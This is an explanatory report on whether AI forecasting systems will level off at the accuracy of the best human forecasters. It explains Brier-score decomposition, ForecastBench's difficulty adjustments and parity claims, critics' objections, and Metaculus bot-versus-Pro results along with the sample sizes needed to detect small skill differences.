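# Whether AI Forecasting Will Stop Improving at the Level of the Best Human Forecasters

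## How forecasts are scored and why some error cannot be removed

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models with access to web search, to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as an election result, a war between two countries or an inflation figure. Skilled people were clearly better at it for several years, but the gap nearly closed during 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standing test (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 2026). In live competition, ten professionals still beat a team of ten AI systems, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

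AI forecasts may keep getting more accurate, or their accuracy may level off near that of the best human forecasters. The hypothesis that it will level off there is called the human ceiling. Nobody expects perfect forecasts, so the disagreement is about how much of the best forecasters' remaining error can be removed, and how. That depends on what forecast error consists of, which is partly a mathematical question.

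### Superforecasters, AI forecasters and prediction markets

The human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with a long record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. It comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on some 500 questions about world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its volunteers, sixty people, into five teams of twelve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) points out that if luck had produced their first-year results, the sixty should have slid back towards the average in the second year. Instead, they beat every other group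 by a wide margin. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question as they revised their estimates, while other participants made fewer than two. The project's later article, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters held their accuracy two years in a row.

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that organises the model's searches and breaks the question into parts. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster built by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, with 212 sources, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system built by Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

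Prediction markets are another source of probabilities. People trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price can be read as a probability. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a contract that paid $1 if Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election. The day before the vote it cost $0.92, which implies a 92% chance. Anyone with good reason to think the price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up, so in theory the price reflects what the traders know.

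### The Brier score

Three sources agreeing on roughly 7% for the common cold is not evidence that 7% is a good forecast, and even in 2040 there will be only one outcome to compare it with. Researchers therefore judge forecasters on many questions at once, most often with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

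Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short article from the US Weather Bureau about rain forecasts. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and is double the one above for any yes-or-no question. Mellers and colleagues use the original scale, so this report halves their figures.

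Brier worried that forecasters were gaming their evaluations by announcing something other than what they believed. Scoring them on the squared gap between forecast and outcome removes that incentive. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely but says 90% to look decisive. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than for saying 50%. Saying 70% lowers the expected score to 0.21, and any other forecast would give a higher one. Scores that make it best to report what you believe are called "proper".

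A Brier score also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score near zero on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so comparing two forecasters' scores means little unless they answered the same questions.

Calibration is the narrower matter of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% occur. The tournament volunteers were well calibrated overall, but when they said 100% early in the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. New York gets rain or snow on about 121 days a year, as Goel and colleagues note, so a forecaster who gives a 33% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

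### The two parts of the error

Call the information that a forecaster has in hand I. Let q be the true chance of the event given I, meaning the share of cases that would turn out "yes" among all cases that look the same on that information. Let p be the probability that the forecaster states. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with chance 1 − q it does not and the score is p². Weight the two by their chances, multiply out, and the expected score for the question comes to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over many questions:

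**Expected Brier score = average of (p − q)² + average of q(1 − q)**

In the rain example, q was 0.7 and p was 0.9, which gives 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. The 0.04 comes from exaggerating the chance of rain. The 0.21 would remain for any forecaster with the same information, however skilled.

The average of (p − q)² measures the error in using information. It is zero for a forecaster who always states the chance that the evidence supports, and it grows with mistakes such as overconfidence, neglect of base rates or misreading a poll. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a general version of the formula that holds for every proper score. They also split this part of the error into bad calibration and the loss from information that the forecaster had but did not use in the forecast.

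Their example shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore useful evidence. Half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening, half have a 10% chance, and the evidence shows which are which. A forecaster ignores the evidence and says 50% every time. Exactly half the events happen, so calibration is perfect, but the score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from ignoring the evidence. Adjusting the numbers afterwards cannot remove this error, because every forecast is the same. Good calibration among top human forecasters therefore does not show that they have used all the information in their evidence.

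The average of q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. For a single question, it is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, 0.09 at 90% (or 10%), just under 0.01 at 99%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. This error is irreducible only for people who have the information I and no more.

One tournament question illustrates this floor. In September 2011, IARPA asked its forecasters whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best of them started near 20%, about the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored about 0.66. Starting at 20% was still reasonable given what anyone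 knew in September. Mellers and colleagues offer the case as a likely example of inherent uncertainty, but concede that "no one knows how much further improvement is possible" in geopolitical forecasting.

### Why more information helps on average

Suppose the evidence so far puts an event at 50%, and a poll due tomorrow will move it to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The irreducible error is 0.25 today and will fall to 0.09 tomorrow, whichever way the poll comes out.

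The same holds in general. New evidence should not move q up or down on average, because any predictable shift should already be included in q. Instead, it spreads q out around its old value, towards the ends of the scale. Plotted against q, the quantity q(1 − q) is an arch that peaks at 50%, so spreading q out lowers the average of q(1 − q). The drop equals the average squared movement in q, which in the example is 0.4² = 0.16. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if a forecaster uses information perfectly, more information never worsens the expected score, and improves it unless every forecast stays the same. In the terms of *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), an extra variable helps only to the extent that it increases the information the forecaster's data carry about the outcome.

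The tournament figures fit this. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters scored about 0.125 in the first week, 0.095 in the middle two weeks and 0.035 in the last week. Their scores improved because they had more information by then, since their judgement can hardly have improved that fast.

The result holds only on average, and a particular piece of news can easily leave a forecaster less sure than before. For example, news that moves a forecast from 10% to 40% raises the irreducible error from 0.09 to 0.24. The result also assumes that forecasters use their information perfectly, which real forecasters do not. Superforecasters' combined forecasts outperformed those of the intelligence community by about 30%, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Intelligence analysts can read secret material as well as newspapers,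 so their irreducible error was presumably no higher than that of the superforecasters, who were volunteers. If so, the superforecasters must have done better because they made better use of the information they had.

### Why a score alone cannot settle the dispute

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 1,000 questions, always with either 90% or 10%, the outcome they consider likelier happens on 900 of them. The squared error is 0.01 on each of those questions and 0.81 on each of the other 100, so the average is 0.09.

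Two different worlds could have produced this record. In one, the events really are 90/10 chances, like draws from a bag with nine red balls and one black, and no fact existed that the forecaster could have used to predict which draws would be black. In the other, every outcome was already fixed by something the forecaster couldn't see, such as a president's secret decision. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09 in both worlds. Nobody could do better in the first, but a forecaster who learned the hidden facts in the second could score zero.

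Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split q(1 − q) further, into a part that comes from facts the forecaster did not observe and a part that is noise even given those facts. Real questions surely involve both. Suppose some findable fact would divide the 90% events into three quarters with a true probability of 99% and one quarter with 63%, and the 10% events into three quarters with 1% and one quarter with 37%. Using that fact would cut the score from 0.09 to about 0.066. No one could tell from the original record whether such a fact exists.

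How uncertain the questions seemed is not a reliable guide to how much of the error was irreducible. IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, but "reasonable" meant reasonable to people with ordinary knowledge of the subject. For probabilities in that range, the irreducible error runs from 0.09 to 0.25, which makes the superforecasters' first-week score of 0.125 look close to the best possible. A better-informed forecaster might have put many of the same questions at 3% or 97%, and then the irreducible error would have been much lower.

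If another forecaster answers the same 1,000 questions at the same time and scores 0.07, and can keep doing it, then at least 0.02 of the original 0.09 was removable. If nobody does better, the remaining error may be impossible to remove, or it may be that nobody has found how to remove it. So the accuracy of the best humans is a reference point, but it cannot by itself serve as an estimate of the limit.

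### Two explanations for a human ceiling

The first explanation is information exhaustion, meaning that top human forecasters already extract nearly everything useful from the available information. Their error in using information, as the formula defines it, is close to zero, and no practical amount of further searching would lower their irreducible error by much. If so, AI will level off near the same point, as any forecaster would. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict on roughly these grounds that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting.

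The other explanation is that the AI itself is limited. On this view, top humans still noticeably misuse their evidence, which leaves headroom (the gap between the best human accuracy and the best possible accuracy), but AI systems fail to use it, perhaps because they learned to reason from human writing. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that "there's something special about the human level", but in its post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will improve far past the best humans.

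A plateau in forecasting scores would look the same on a chart whether the available information is exhausted or the obstacle is in how AI systems learn. Better reasoning over the same evidence should be enough to end the plateau if the obstacle is in learning, but it would gain almost nothing if the information is exhausted.

The proposed routes past the human level act on different parts of the formula. Training a model on how past questions turned out mostly reduces error in using information, since it teaches the model how to weigh the evidence it has, though it may also teach the model where to look for more. Averaging several forecasts reduces the same error because individual mistakes partly cancel. When the forecasters know different things, combining their forecasts also enlarges I and so lowers the irreducible error. Gathering more evidence lowers irreducible error directly, but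 whether top human forecasters have left any evidence to gather depends on what counts as "available" in the definition of information exhaustion. An AI system might be able to read ten thousand pages of provincial court filings before a question closes, which a team of people cannot do. If those pages count as available, top humans have not exhausted the information, however well they use what they read.

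## The ForecastBench comparison with superforecasters

The claim that AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans rests largely on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, has run it since 2024. If the comparison is sound, AI has reached the level at which a human ceiling would stop its improvement.

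### Dataset questions and market questions

Many earlier tests of AI forecasting used questions about past events whose answers became known only after the model's training data ended. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that developers often know this end date only roughly, and that each new model makes the old questions useless. They therefore use only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted.

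The Institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 article by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Most dataset questions require forecasts for several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

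The other half are market questions, which the Institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Examples are whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025, and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main "tournament" leaderboard, entrants see the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline. They may also use search, scaffolds, extra training and combinations of models. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally.

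### The superforecaster median

The human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the participants could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question received about eight forecasts, and the researchers scored the median. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

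A group's median forecast is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast. Suppose three forecasters give an event 50%, 70% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, while the median forecast scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, an average of 0.517, while the median scores 0.49. The median beats the members' average score by 0.027 either way. The mean forecast, which here is also 70%, always has an advantage when members disagree, equal to the average squared distance between their forecasts and the mean. The median usually has a similar advantage, but this isn't guaranteed.

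In the example, the forecaster who said 90% beats the group if the event happens. But it is hard to know beforehand who that will be. Karger and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all participants consistently beat the combined forecasts of only the best 5, 10 or 30.

An AI system that ties with the superforecaster median is therefore probably more accurate than most of the individual superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the benchmark as the score of "the typical superforecaster", which understates its accuracy. AI developers can also combine forecasts. xAI's early entry averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model, though eight runs of one model probably share more mistakes than eight people do.

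### Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions

By 2026, AI systems were answering questions that the superforecasters had never seen. Easy questions give everyone low Brier scores, so the Institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from each score.

The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market's own forecast on the day the entries were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's code and data, works through the superforecasters' score. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. On these, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The Institute then adds back the market's average error over all the questions in the pool, 0.0769, for a final score of 0.0596. This method assumes that markets stay equally accurate over time. If prices have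 become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, the adjustment understates how good the newer systems are.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question's difficulty. A question on which nearly everyone did badly gets a high difficulty number. Systems that answered both old and new questions link the two sets. If the superforecasters beat an older system by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that older system by 0.03 on later questions, the method rates the superforecasters and the new system as equal.

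That works only if the older model keeps forecasting equally well, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. The Institute stops using models to estimate difficulty a year after their training data ends, so comparing 2024 with 2026 requires several models in sequence, and each step adds some error. In the Institute's simulations, where the true ranking was known, the ranking adjusted for difficulty had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by plain Brier scores.

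Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.0596 on market questions becomes a Brier Index of 75.6.

That figure was 80.3 in April. The forecasts have not changed since then, but the markets had larger errors on the questions that joined the pool later, which raised the amount that the Institute adds back. A superforecaster score is therefore comparable only with an AI score from the same date, and even the gap between those two scores can change slightly as the pool changes.

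### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In October 2025, the best AI model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points, and the leading models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Bastani and colleagues used a linear trend to project that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and kept the same projected date. Grok and a system from the forecasting company Cassi were tied for second place behind the superforecasters.

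The gap was still 0.017 in March. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds now expected parity later than before, in March 2027, or in May 2027 if they fitted the line to Brier Index scores. The dates differ because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. They caution that they fitted these lines to a small number of models over roughly two years, and that their intervals do not account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

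| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap | Projected parity (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 | no date given | Karger and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | Bastani and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | Bastani and colleagues |
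| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) | Kučinskas and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.001 | | Harford |

The 2024 scores are unadjusted, and the last row converts Harford's Brier Index figures back into Brier scores.

AI systems then improved faster than the line. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system first passed them on market questions on 29 June, according to Dominus. On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

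The evidence for this was a set of one-sided p-values. Cassi's was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14. None is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But this doesn't show that the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small but real human lead could also produce p-values around 0.15.

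The earlier projections were for the date when the scores would be equal, a stricter standard than a statistical tie. AI had almost met that standard by September, when the best systems had a Brier Index of 68.8 and the superforecasters had 68.9. The projection of November 2026 was therefore slightly too late, and those of March and May 2027 were about six and eight months too late. All the intervals included the actual date, but they were about two years wide. The forecasts for each kind of question were more accurate. In January, the Institute had projected parity in June for dataset questions and in August for market questions, and each came one or two months early.

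People who relied on judgement were further off. The Institute surveyed several groups about when AI would beat its superforecaster benchmark, and published the answers in February 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster as saying that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". By September, AI had closed nearly all of the remaining gap. It had not strictly beaten the benchmark, but it was much closer than forecasts of 2030 or 2033 suggested.

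A few months of tied scores are almost no evidence of a ceiling at the human level, because the human score is so uncertain that a steadily improving system would also stay statistically tied with it for a long time. On market questions, the human score is based on 57 answers, and its 95% interval extends about 0.017 points to either side. In October 2025, AI systems were improving on these questions by 0.015 points a year. At that rate, a system would need about a year after matching the human score to move outside the interval.

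### The 17 submissions above the human score

The July announcement also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a separate, preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. A system joins this leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically ten days after the system enters. The shortest forecast horizon for these questions is a week, so a system's first ranking depends entirely on week-ahead forecasts.

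Early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this board in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April. The Institute responds that its own checks suggest the early results are robust, and it expected many of the 17 to stay ahead.

The 17 results are also not independent. Three came from one company, Torchcast, and the Institute compared all 17 with the same human score, using the same adjustment. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, or if the adjustment slightly favours recent entries, all 17 benefited.

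Even so, a lasting lead would mean that top humans made avoidable errors on dataset questions, at least under the conditions of the test. Those errors could come from imprecise base rates. Much of the work in the question about Philippine riots is looking up old monthly counts and calculating how often they exceed the average. Each superforecaster had about eleven dataset questions with up to eight dates each, so the full task came to nearly a hundred probabilities in nine days. People working that fast will estimate by eye some base rates that a program would calculate.

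For this reason, the result does not apply to elections or wars. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already do it. Outperforming people on such questions is a real gain in accuracy, but it shows little about whether AI can outperform them on one-off events, which may have no data series to consult. Cassi's lead on market questions is more relevant to one-off events, but in August it was only one Brier Index point, 76.6 to 75.6.

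### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the most persistent critic of the parity claim, sells forecasts made by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human score has been frozen since July 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. Superforecasters have probably not become much more accurate in two years, except by using AI themselves. The objection is stronger when applied to the statistical extrapolation from the 2024 questions to today's, which the Institute agrees "grows less reliable over time".

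Good Judgment also argues that the exercise did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is an exaggeration, since participants could discuss the questions for roughly half of the nine days. But they did not work in lasting teams or revise their forecasts for months as news came in, both of which helped superforecasters win the IARPA tournament. A basic Good Judgment project also has at least 16 superforecasters on each question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a well-organised human team can do, and AI could match the superforecasters' score on it while still being behind such a team. However, the AI systems did not get to revise their forecasts either, and they could do so easily.

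Another objection is that AI systems get many attempts. The Institute tests new systems every two weeks, and one participant in its survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". By August 2026, Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to analyse. The highest scorer among so many has probably benefited from luck as well as skill. But luck alone is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. The gap shrank over two years, three separate organisations tied with the superforecasters, and the best AI score was still level with theirs in September, when more questions had resolved. Luck would be a much better explanation if one entry had narrowly beaten the benchmark and the rest were far behind.

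AI developers can also practise for the dataset questions. The superforecasters had not seen these questions before, but the templates and data sources are now public, so a company can build a system around them. The system would gain real skill at these questions, but it may be worse at other kinds of questions than its ranking suggests.

The market questions have weaknesses too. They are supposed to test judgement about unusual events, but Good Judgment found that the Institute's examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. According to Dominus, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% for half of the market questions. Most competent forecasters will get nearly the same score on those, which makes differences in skill harder to detect.

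Entrants can also rely on the market price. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it had copied 26 of the 122 prices exactly. Good Judgment suspects that current systems do something similar. The superforecasters also had the prices, and at least some used them. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Access to the prices therefore doesn't make the contest unfair, but a tie could partly reflect both sides' reliance on them.

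The Institute's interpretation is more cautious than many of the headlines. It says that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also says that the test can still measure further improvement. It calls the superforecaster median "a human reference point" and says that AI systems may surpass it.

### The new superforecaster round

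In July, the Institute promised new superforecaster forecasts for the fall of 2026, new dataset questions, and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. It was still gathering human forecasts when Harford described the project in a column written in September and published on 15 October. No results had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November, that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". He had talked with the Institute's staff, but still relied on the July announcement for this claim.

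The latest published overall scores, reported in Harford's column, are 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for the public. The leaderboard updates nightly, and a difference of 0.1 is small enough that the top two could switch places without any real change in skill.

If people and current AI systems answer the same questions in the new round, the Institute can compare them without relying on a series of adjustments spanning two years. That would resolve the complaint about the frozen score for a while, but Good Judgment would still be dissatisfied if the superforecasters again worked quickly and without lasting teams. The company has asked instead for an open contest in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions proposed by decision-makers.

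## Live contests with professional forecasters and how a plateau would show

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest series called FutureEval in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions at the same time. Their scores can therefore be compared without the adjustments needed to compare ForecastBench's 2024 human forecasts with those of today's AI systems. Metaculus repeats the contest every few months, so a plateau at the human level should eventually show up in the scores. That could take years, because people and AI systems share only about a hundred questions each season.

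### Ten Pros against ten bots

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed in the spring 2026 season on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus paid ten Pro forecasters, people with strong records on the site, to answer 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without seeing the Pros' answers.

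Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by their results on questions that the Pros do not answer. Picking the bots that did best on the shared questions would count their luck on those questions as skill. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros give an event 70% and the bots give it 60%. The bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it does not. If 70% is the true chance, the bots average about −2 on questions like this.

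Because the score is logarithmic, a confident mistake lowers it sharply. If the bot team gave 2% to something that the Pros put at 60%, and it happened, the score for that question would be −340. That would lower the average over 99 questions by 3.4 points.

### From clear defeats to near parity

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
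| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value that Wilson published.

In the first season, the Pros beat all 34 bots that had answered enough questions to compare, 31 of them by a statistically significant margin. Some of the bots' mistakes came from using information badly, not from missing news. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* compared forecasts on related questions, where the chances of B and C should add up to the chance of A. The Pros' sums were 2% too high on average, and the bot team's were 24% too high. A bot can stop making such errors and still be far from any limit on what can be known.

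For the next three seasons the bots did not catch up. After the fourth season, Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging". The multiple-choice questions it introduced in early 2025 may have contributed, since the bots did especially badly on them. By spring 2026, however, the bot team's score had risen by almost 19 points, far more than chance would explain, so the first four scores were not evidence of a lasting plateau.

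In the spring contest, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely by chance if the teams were evenly matched question by question. But many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average scores were nearly equal. Bolder forecasts by the Pros could produce this pattern, because a forecaster can win more questions without being more accurate. If events have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 70% on seven questions out of ten, but loses by enough on the other three to have a worse average score.

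In spring, the bots did better on numeric questions (+3.47) than on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) or multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Metaculus gives these differences little weight because there were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

In summer, the Pros' lead shrank to 0.26 points. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the lead could easily be luck. Individual rankings changed more. Only four Pros beat every bot, down from nine of ten in spring, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

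Individual rankings are less reliable than the team score, because the best of many bots has probably been lucky. There were also more bots in summer, 274 compared with 173. However, the Pros could adjust their forecasts after seeing their colleagues', which gave each Pro some of the benefit of a team that the bots didn't have.

### The Metaculus Cups

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus calls the most popular human tournament on its site, though bots can't win prizes. According to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), the best bot came 25th in one 2025 Cup, and in the next, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten.

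In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led.

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
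| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

Bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but still describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to stringent tests. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as one of two results supporting the claim that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

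The Cups are good evidence that bots now compete with strong human forecasters, but they cannot show which side is slightly better. Each Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, and most of the contestants are amateurs. The rankings also change quickly, and only two of the people in the spring top ten were still in the top ten in the July standings, where one of Preseen's bots was 40th. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

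### The small change from spring to summer

The bot team gained one point between spring and summer 2026, after gaining almost 19 between the previous comparison and spring. Wilson's p-value for the one-point change is 0.784, so the result is compatible with both no improvement and a gain of several points. It therefore doesn't establish a plateau, although the curve appears to flatten at the human level on a chart.

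The summer score is imprecise. Its standard error, which is the typical gap between an average over a limited number of questions and the average over an endless supply of similar ones, can be calculated from the published figures. The two-sided p-value of 0.935 means that the score was about 0.082 standard errors from zero. That distance was 0.26 points, so one standard error is about 3.2 points.

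The standard error for spring was only about 1.8 points. The summer score is closer to zero but is weaker evidence of parity, because it is compatible with either side leading by six points. Weighting each season by its precision gives a combined score of about −1, with a 95% interval from −4 to 2.

The change is more uncertain than either score because the errors in both contribute to it. Its standard error is the square root of 1.8² + 3.2², or about 3.7 points. The p-value of 0.784 implies nearly the same figure, 3.6. The true change could therefore be between a loss of six points and a gain of eight.

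Suppose the bots' true gain was either zero, meaning a stall, or 3.6 points, which is what four months of progress would bring at the rate Metaculus estimates for AI models. The observed gain of one point is about 0.3 standard errors from zero and 0.7 from 3.6, so it is only about 1.25 times as likely under a stall as under continued progress. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the summer season should now put the chance of a stall at about 56%.

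### Why a lead can look like a tie

Suppose two forecasters answer questions that are really coin flips. The better one correctly says 50% every time. The other is always off by D, so they say 55% if D = 0.05.

The better forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 on every question. The other's is 0.25 + D² − D when the event happens and 0.25 + D² + D when it does not. The better forecaster therefore leads by D² on average, but chance moves the lead on any single question up or down by D. When D is small, D² is much smaller, so chance affects the result of a single question far more than the difference in skill does.

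Averaging over n questions shrinks the effect of luck to a standard error of D/√n. The usual test asks for a lead of about two standard errors. The expected lead reaches that size when D² = 2D/√n, which gives

**n = 4/D²**

The formula 4/D² gives 1,600 questions for a five-point difference (D = 0.05), 400 for a ten-point difference, and 10,000 for a two-point difference. With that many questions, the observed lead will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors takes about twice as many questions, or 3,200 for a five-point difference.

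Easier questions need smaller samples. If the true chance is 90% and the weaker forecaster says 95%, just under 600 questions are enough. The calculation also assumes the outcomes are independent. Ten questions that all depend on the same war or interest rate decision provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

The same formula applies almost exactly to head-to-head scores. If the bots gave the true chance on every coin-flip question and the Pros were always five percentage points off, the bots would lead by only about half a point per question. Metaculus has been asking the Pros about 100 questions a season, with three seasons a year, so asking 1,600 would take more than five years. In a single season of 99 coin-flip questions, the difference between their forecasts would have to be about 20 percentage points to stand out. A bot team that was already more accurate than the Pros could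 easily spend several seasons in a statistical tie with them.

### What the trend in model scores shows

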